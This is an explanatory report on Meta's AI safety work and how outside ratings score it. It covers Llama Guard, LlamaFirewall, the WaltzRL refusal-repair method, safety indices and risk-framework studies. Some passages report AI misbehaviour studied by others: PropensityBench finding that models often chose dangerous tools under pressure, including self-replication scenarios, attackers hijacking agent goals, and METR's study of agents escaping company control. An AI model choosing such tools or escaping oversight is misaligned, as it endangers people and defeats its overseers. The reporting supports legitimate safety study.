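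Meta released the weights and has since published newer versions and other tools. Prompt Guard scans for jailbreaks and prompt injection, and Code Shield checks model-written code for security flaws. LlamaFirewall, from 2025, combines checks like these to protect agents. One part checks an agent's reasoning for signs that an attacker has changed the agent's goal.

These tools are useful because a small company can add a filter without building one. Their main weakness is that anyone who downloads an open model can run it without them.

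### The Alignment Waltz

A filter like Llama Guard is also a problem for honest users, because it blocks a whole reply even if only one sentence is dangerous. In Meta's own tests on Llama 3, the filter roughly doubled false refusals. *The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from MSL and Johns Hopkins University, presents WaltzRL, a method that tries to repair bad replies instead of blocking them.

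WaltzRL uses two models. One talks to the user, and the other checks its replies and suggests improvements:

1. The first model drafts a reply.
2. The second privately reasons about the draft, then labels it as unsafe, as an unnecessary refusal, or as neither.
3. If the label is "neither", the user gets the draft.
4. Otherwise the first model receives written feedback, but not the private reasoning, and revises its reply. The models can repeat this up to a fixed limit.

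Both models learn by trial and error at the same time. The first earns 1 point for a reply that is safe and doesn't refuse without good reason, and 0 for any other. A separate AI judge decides. The second model's reward is

α × improvement × label + λ × label + γ × format

"Improvement" is the first model's score after the feedback minus its score before. "Label" is 1 if the second model agreed with the judge about the draft, and "format" is 1 if its output was in the right form. The Greek letters are weights.

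Suppose all three weights are 1. If the second model correctly labels a draft as unsafe and its advice fixes the problem, it earns 3 points. If the label is correct but the advice doesn't help, it earns 2. If the label is wrong, it earns only 1, even if the reply gets better. The researchers multiplied the improvement score by the label score because otherwise the model improved replies at the expense of labeling drafts correctly.

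The formula cancels the penalty that the researchers intended for advice that makes a reply worse. A reply can get worse only if the draft was good, and the second model gives advice on a good draft only when it has mislabeled that draft. The label then scores 0, which cancels the penalty, so the model loses the point for the label but nothing extra for making the reply worse.

The results are still strong. Unsafe replies fell from 39.0% to 4.6% on one set of jailbreaks, and unnecessary refusals fell from 45.3% to 9.9% on a test with harmless requests that sound dangerous. Most safety training improves one of these measures at the expense of the other.

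Part of the improvement came from using a second model. Even without the joint training, the pair did better than one model alone, although the second model gave advice far too often. When the researchers replaced the advice with a standard sentence based on the correct label, the results were worse than WaltzRL's, so the first model benefited from a specific explanation, especially when it had refused a harmless request.

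WaltzRL depends on a judge that can recognize a bad reply. It is reasonable to expect this when the request is for bomb instructions, but not when the work is too advanced for anyone to check, which is the central difficulty in supervising stronger models. The method also doesn't address deception. WaltzRL is a good paper on refusals, and close to what a product team would want.

How much the paper adds to Meta's count also depends on the counting rule. Under ETO's rule, it would count as one paper for Meta. Strauss and colleagues would give Meta at least 0.6 of a paper, since six of the ten authors list MSL as an affiliation. The Future of Life Institute counts only papers that could plausibly help prevent a catastrophe, and whether this one could is a matter of opinion.

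### Benchmarks and general problems

Meta has published some benchmarks, including the cybersecurity tests it used on Llama 3, and it also relies on benchmarks developed by others. University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model* describes PropensityBench, which the university developed with Scale AI and which Meta ran on Muse Spark. The benchmark gives a model simulated access to dangerous tools, puts it under pressure, for example by limiting its resources, and records whether it chooses to use them. Its 5,874 scenarios cover biological and chemical security, hacking, and models that spread copies of themselves.

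Models often chose the dangerous tool, even when they were unable to use it. Muse Spark did so less often than other leading models. Running the test was useful safety work, but it wouldn't add to a count of Meta's papers. Google DeepMind would get credit under ETO's rule because it contributed to the benchmark.

Meta has published less on the general problems. Nine papers in more than three years is a small number for a company with thousands of people working on AI, and Meta didn't name an interpretability team when the Future of Life Institute asked about its safety teams. The MSL alignment researcher profiled by MATS hopes that models will eventually take an active part in their own alignment. The profile links to an earlier paper on introspection in AI, but its example of work at Meta is a section of the April 2026 Muse Spark report.

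The institute's count excludes model cards, and probably the Muse reports too. If so, 44 pages on Muse Spark's behavior added nothing to Meta's total, although some of that work could have been a paper. Counting all three Muse reports would raise the total from 9 to 12, but it wouldn't close the gap with Meta's rivals, because they publish reports on their models too.

Meta may also do more to support outside researchers than the index suggests. The institute found no formal mentorship program at Meta, but MATS lists a stream called "MSL Deep Alignment". The institute cited MATS streams as evidence of mentorship at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It may have missed Meta's stream, or the stream may have started after the institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026. The institute also found no dedicated grants from Meta for outside safety research.

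### Why Meta has published so little on general problems

A late start is part of the explanation. Meta had no papers on the institute's list in 2023, published its first Framework in 2025, and formed MSL that summer. But it had employed AI researchers at FAIR since 2013, so it could have started earlier. OpenAI's count rose from 2 papers in 2023 to 12 in 2024. Meta's fell from 5 in 2024 to 1 in 2025. A late start can't explain that fall, but Meta's frequent reorganizations might. With numbers this small, the drop could also be chance.

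There is good evidence that Meta's focus on products affected the kind of safety research it did. Llama Guard came from the product-focused generative AI group less than a month after Meta moved most of the Responsible AI team there. Both Llama Guard and WaltzRL deal with problems that every chatbot company has to solve.

But Meta's rivals also have products to sell. Delaney and colleagues found that 39% of the three companies' safety papers were about better ways to train models on human feedback, which also makes the models more useful to customers. Another 24% were about interpretability, which has a less obvious commercial benefit, so pressure to sell products evidently didn't stop those companies from doing such work.

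Leaders' doubts about catastrophic risk are a plausible cause, but the evidence is only indirect. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has long dismissed the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. Strauss and colleagues trace much alignment research to people who took that idea seriously, so a company whose leaders rejected it would have had less reason to pay for the research. The institute found no strategy from Meta for existential risk, but it didn't find an explicit plan for controlling superhuman AI at Anthropic either. Worrying about the risk doesn't guarantee research, since Elon Musk has warned about it for years and his company xAI has no papers on the institute's list.

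Meta could also be doing research that it doesn't publish. Delaney and colleagues give several reasons a company might keep safety work to itself, including that the results might help competitors or foreign governments and that the staff might not want to write a paper. Meta withholds details of its chemical and biological safeguards, but there's no evidence that it has a general policy against publishing alignment research. FAIR's long record of open publication makes such a policy unlikely, at least before MSL.

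The argument that Meta keeps research secret is stronger for research on harm from its products. The public learned about Facebook's internal studies of extremism and polarization largely from leaks and reporters. Strauss and colleagues argue that AI companies have a similar incentive for secrecy, because data on how people use their products could expose them to lawsuits. They used a keyword search and found the equivalent of only six papers from all five companies on topics such as flattery, persuasion and addictive features. None dealt with addiction or with people forming relationships with chatbots. Meta has the users and the data to study both. It may have studied them privately, as Facebook did with polarization, or it may not have studied them.

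## How outside ratings score Meta

Several outside groups rate AI companies on safety. They mostly place Meta behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and ahead of companies that publish very little. In the best-known rating, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, Meta's grade rose from an F in December 2024 to a D+ in July 2026.

The raters work from policies, model reports, benchmark results, news stories and sometimes a company's survey answers. A panel or a few researchers judge these against a list of good practices. Nobody can count the accidents a company has prevented, so a company whose managers ignore an excellent policy may outscore a careful company that writes little down. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) only assume that policies that are better on paper go with lower risk in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a study for the nonprofit SaferAI.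 eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business customers that the grades don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

| Edition | Meta's grade | Rank | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | F (0.65) | 6th of 6 | 42 |
| July 2025 | D (1.06) | 5th of 7 | 33 |
| December 2025 | D (1.10) | 6th of 8 | 35 |
| July 2026 | D+ (1.32) | 4th of 9 | 37 |

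Tom's Guide reported the first result under the headline *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. Meta's score rose most between that edition and the next. Meta published its first Framework in that period, but the institute also shortened its list of indicators, so it's hard to tell how much of the rise came from changes at Meta.

Meta would have risen from sixth place to fourth in 2026 even if its score had stayed at 1.10, because the two companies just ahead of it fell below that score. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave xAI 1.17 and Z.ai 1.12. By July 2026, xAI had dropped to 0.65 and Z.ai to 0.88.

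### From six domains to one grade

The index covers six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter for each domain in their own field. They could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute turned the letters into numbers (4.0 for an A, 1.3 for a D+, 0 for an F) and averaged the reviewers' grades to get a domain score. The total is a plain average:

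overall score = sum of the six domain scores / 6

Every domain therefore counts for a sixth, whether it has four indicators or ten.

The published letter grades appear to be rounded down. OpenAI's 2.28 is a C in the scorecard because a C+ starts at 2.3, although the same score is listed as a C+ in the text of the Future of Life Institute's full report. An F in a domain can therefore stand for any score below 0.7. Rounding down is also why Meta's six letter grades average only 1.05 when converted back into numbers, while its published score is 1.32.

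| Domain | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Latest change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | D | D+ | +0.3 |
| Current harms | D+ | D+ | D- | −0.6 |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | D+ | C- | +0.4 |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | D- | D | D+ | +0.3 |
| Information sharing | D | D- | D+ | +0.6 |

The changes in the last column add up to 1.0, or about 0.17 when divided by six. Meta's total rose by 0.22, and the difference comes from decimals that the letter grades leave out.

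### Why Meta's grades changed in July 2026

Meta had published a new Framework and the long Muse Spark report by June 3, 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence. Reviewers praised the Framework's "strong threat modeling" and credited Meta for running more internal and external tests. They also noted that Meta's bug bounties (payments to people who report flaws) cover catastrophic risks.

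Reviewers also complained that Meta hadn't tested its model for manipulating people, that its treatment of chemical and biological risks was inadequate, and that the board had no power over releases. They objected, too, that Meta had weakened its promise to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) made this its main point about the whole industry. The old promise already let Meta avoid pausing in several ways, so Meta gave up less than the criticism suggests. The complaint that Meta leaves its thresholds "undisclosed" is also too strong, because the new Framework gives numbers for hacking and loss of control, though not for fraud.

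Meta's information-sharing score probably rose partly because the company answered the institute's own survey in 2026. It hadn't answered in 2025, according to AllMind's *It's 'kind of jarring'*, a summary of a Fortune story. Taking part is one of the domain's ten indicators. If a reviewer weighted all ten equally and gave an A for answering and an F for not answering, the survey alone would have raised the domain score by 0.4 points. The actual reviewers may have given it much less weight. Meta still publishes neither a behavior specification nor its system prompt (the standing instructions it gives its chatbot), and reviewers described its disclosure record as weak.

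The survey also helped Meta's governance rating, because Meta used it to share details of its whistleblowing policy. Reviewers thought the policy reasonable but marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee.

Meta's grade fell in only one domain, current harms, where the institute had added indicators for major safety incidents and military use. A reviewer called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues", citing a $375 million jury finding, and the panel also considered Meta's sexual-companion chatbots. Meta, like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had dropped an earlier ban on military uses of its models.

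Of the eight companies in both editions, four got a better grade for current harms, two got the same grade, and only Meta and DeepSeek got a worse one, so the new indicators don't seem to have made the domain harder for everyone. Poor benchmark results may have hurt Meta's grade even before the new indicators. In its evidence for the December 2025 edition, Future of Life Institute (2025) lists an average score of 0.71 out of 1 for Llama 4 Maverick on a benchmark based on government rules and company policies. GPT-5 scored 0.93 and xAI's Grok 4 scored 0.40.

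Existential safety covers plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed people. Meta got an F for the third edition in a row, though reviewers noticed that it had started to engage with the subject. Meta's short list of papers on extreme risks also counts in this domain. Fs are common here. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI in its headline for their terrible grades, but Z.ai and Alibaba also got Fs, and the three leaders got only Ds.

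The evidence for the July grade closed in June, so the grade doesn't reflect the Muse agent, the departure of the Virtue AI staff or the missing Muse Wonder report. It also predates Muse Spark Open, which could lower Meta's score on the indicator for stopping people from training away a model's safeguards.

### How much Meta discloses about its models

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index is narrower and measures only how much a developer reveals about building, testing and distributing its main model. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth a point. Many have little to do with safety, such as whether a company discloses what it pays the people who label its data.

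| Edition | Meta | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 54 | 37 |
| 2024 | 60 | 58 |
| 2025 | 31 | 40 |

Meta had the highest score of the ten developers in Stanford HAI's 2023 transparency index. *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* describes even the top scores, which ran from 47 to 54, as unimpressive. Stanford HAI reports that by 2025 Meta was last among the six companies scored every year, and cites the lack of a technical report for Llama 4.

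Meta's 29-point drop overstates the change in its behavior. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) revised its indicators, making several stricter, and added companies that hadn't taken part before. The average score fell by 18 points, but Meta went from 2 points above the average to 9 below it, so the stricter indicators can't easily explain its whole drop.

Some of the lost points are debatable. In Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, Meta gets nothing for disclosing energy use, because it gave the power of its chips in watts and not the total energy. It also gave the number of hours the chips ran, so a reader can do the multiplication for Llama 4 Maverick:

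2.38 million chip-hours × 700 watts ≈ 1,670 megawatt-hours

That is roughly what the indicator requires, though the real figure could be lower because 700 watts is the chips' peak power. Other zeros are harder to dispute, because Meta named no source of licensed data and said nothing about how it had filtered its training data or who had written new material for it.

The 2025 edition rated Llama 4. The Muse reports should earn Meta more points for testing, but they won't raise its score on most of the questions about data and labor.

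### Scoring Meta's written promises

SaferAI rates companies on how well they manage risk. *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says* (Chow, 2024) reports that SaferAI called Meta's risk management "very weak" in October 2024, before Meta had a Framework. Stelling and colleagues later scored the frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit, using 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% if its treatment is exemplary.

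Meta scored 21%, fourth of the twelve. Anthropic led with 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 51%.

| Dimension | Meta | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 23% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 27% | 17% |
| Risk treatment | 20% | 21% |
| Risk governance | 15% | 20% |

Meta scored best on risk modeling, where its 41% was the highest of any company. It had published specific threat scenarios and promised to map the routes to each catastrophe, while most of its rivals only named broad categories of risk. Meta ranked ninth of twelve on governance. An earlier SaferAI rating, which Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) reproduces, gave Meta 0% on whether it had an executive risk officer with enough resources.

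The same scoring gave Meta 75% for having defined how it makes "go/no-go" decisions, level with Anthropic and ahead of OpenAI. At that time the Framework left the decision to an unnamed "leadership team". Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria assess whether a process exists, not how good it is.

The 21% score applies to Meta's 2025 Framework. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. Meta had replaced the 2025 Framework by then.

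In 2023, Meta and other companies made the Biden administration a set of promises, including to test their models, protect unreleased weights and report their models' limitations. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Meta met 20 of the 30, or 66.7%, and tied with Amazon for fifth among the 16 companies. The average was 53%, and OpenAI came first with 83.3%.

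One of the ten indicators Meta missed is about safety staff. To earn the point, a company had to identify a trust and safety team and show that it gave the team enough resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection earned it, so OpenAI and Anthropic missed it too. The study's deadline was a year after Meta broke up its Responsible AI team.

Meta also scored zero on protecting model weights, as did ten other companies. It had published the weights of its main models by then, so there was less to protect, although the promise covered unreleased models too. In an earlier rating, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence compared the policies companies had sent to the British government in 2023 with the government's own advice. It gave Meta 48% and Anthropic 82%. Most of the points Meta lost were for securing weights and monitoring misuse, both of which conflict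 with giving a model away.

### Where the ratings agree

| Rating | What it judges | Meta's score | Rank | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Safety practice in general | D+ (1.32) | 4th of 9 | To June 2026 |
| Transparency Index | Disclosure about one model | 31 of 100 | Last of the 6 scored every year | Llama 4 |
| Stelling and colleagues | The text of the Framework | 21% | 4th of 12 | 2025 Framework |
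| Wang and colleagues | Promises to the White House | 66.7% | Joint 5th of 16 | To the end of 2024 |

Meta's scores of 66.7% and 21% measure very different things. It earned the first by meeting 20 criteria, many of them easy, while the second comes from a comparison with nuclear power.

The ranks are easier to compare. Anthropic and OpenAI beat Meta in the AI Safety Index and in both studies of written promises. Google usually does too, but Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind because, they explain, Meta's Framework was more explicit about threats and monitoring, while Google's relied on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch, which covers more than the framework, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Meta therefore does better when raters look only at its policy than when they also count research and other evidence of what it does.

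The raters also criticize how Meta governs its safety decisions, which matters more for its safety staff than any total score. SaferAI scored governance as the Framework's weakest dimension, and the institute's reviewers complained that the board couldn't stop a release and that nobody audited Meta's compliance with its own policy.

Some of the ratings that agree are not fully independent of each other. The AI Safety Index takes its framework indicators and part of its evidence from SaferAI, and some of its research data from AI Lab Watch. Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman worked on both the Stanford index and the White House study. If one group misreads a Meta document, the mistake could affect several ratings.

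### Do the raters' views decide the grades?

The Future of Life Institute is a campaigning organization, and its reviewers include Stuart Russell and David Krueger, both well known for warning about advanced AI. In comments published with the July edition, Krueger called the companies' lack of credible safety plans "scandalous". The index also counts whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now. That call would be hard for Meta to endorse because it named its main AI organization Meta Superintelligence Labs.

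Existential safety is the domain most open to this objection, and Meta's score can be worked out without it. Meta's six domain scores add up to 7.92 (1.32 × 6). Its F in existential safety was worth between 0 and 0.7, so the other five domains average between 1.4 and 1.6. Meta would still get a D+ and rank fourth.

The reviewers' outlook could also influence their grades in other domains. But Meta also did badly on the Stanford index, which doesn't depend on any view about extinction. The institute doesn't seem to favor its supporters, either. Elon Musk supported it early on, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), and his company xAI got an F.

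SaferAI has a more ordinary conflict of interest. It helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, then ranked it third, one place above Meta. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and they publish the reasons for every score so that readers can check them.

### Small panels

There are only seven reviewers, and not all of them grade every domain. Suppose five reviewers grade each domain and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The standard error of a domain score is then 0.7/√5, or about 0.31. If the errors in the six domains are independent, the standard error of the overall score is 0.31/√6, or about 0.13. The standard error of the difference between two editions is then about 0.18, only slightly less than Meta's rise of 0.22.

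The real uncertainty could be larger or smaller. A reviewer who is harsh in one domain is probably harsh in all of them, which makes each total less certain. But six of the seven reviewers also graded the previous edition, so some of that harshness cancels out in a comparison of the two editions. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, but it could publish their spread without naming anyone. Meta's 0.69-point gap from third place is much harder to attribute to chance than its rise.

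The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* and *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (both 2025) reproduce SaferAI scores of 33% and 36% for Meta, the highest of five companies on both. Stelling and colleagues later gave Meta 23% and 27%. Meta hadn't replaced its Framework in between, so the scorers' criteria or judgments must have changed. Wang and colleagues asked simpler questions, but their two scorers still disagreed at first on about a quarter of the answers.

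### Credit for paperwork and penalties for silence

A company can raise its score through better writing. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They deliberately credited any constructive step, whatever else a company did.

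The institute's reviewers are less generous because they can weigh a bad record against a good policy. They did this with Meta's whistleblowing policy, and probably with its harm to children. Still, much of Meta's progress in July came from publishing a better policy, a longer report and some survey answers. Meta could do all of that without making its models any safer, although the report did include real tests, some with bad results.

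Written commitments have some value of their own. Outsiders can't hold a company to a promise it never wrote down, and California can now fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a better framework gives the state more to enforce.

The opposite complaint is that companies lose points for keeping quiet. Meta may have more safety staff, and give them more say, than anyone outside knows. The institute admits that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. Wang and colleagues defend scoring only what companies publish, arguing that the companies made their promises publicly and control their own scores. They accept that secrecy can be legitimate, especially about weight security. But for each of the three indicators on this, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so some disclosure must be possible.

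That defense works well for Meta's staffing and authority, because disclosing how many people test its models, or whether any of them can block a release, wouldn't help an attacker. It works less well for details of safeguards against biological weapons, where a company may be right to stay silent.

### Meta's response

Meta has said little in public about its grades. It didn't immediately reply when The Philadelphia Inquirer asked about the December 2025 index, and neither did Anthropic or OpenAI. Google DeepMind sent a statement about continuing to improve, and xAI sent "Legacy media lies," which seemed to be an automated reply.

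Meta has cooperated more than that silence suggests. It was one of seven companies that filled in their own reports for Stanford's 2025 index, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Anthropic did not, so Stanford's researchers filled in its report. In another change, Meta answered the institute's survey the next year, although it gave only names when asked about its safety teams.

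Meta has also let outsiders examine more than its publications. In early 2026 the evaluator METR ran a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside a company could escape the company's control. Meta took part along with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The study gave no letter grades, so it is less useful for headlines, but an assessor who works with the companies can ask about things they haven't published. In a similar study of release decisions, assessors could ask Meta's safety staff whether they had ever objected to a launch and what happened next.
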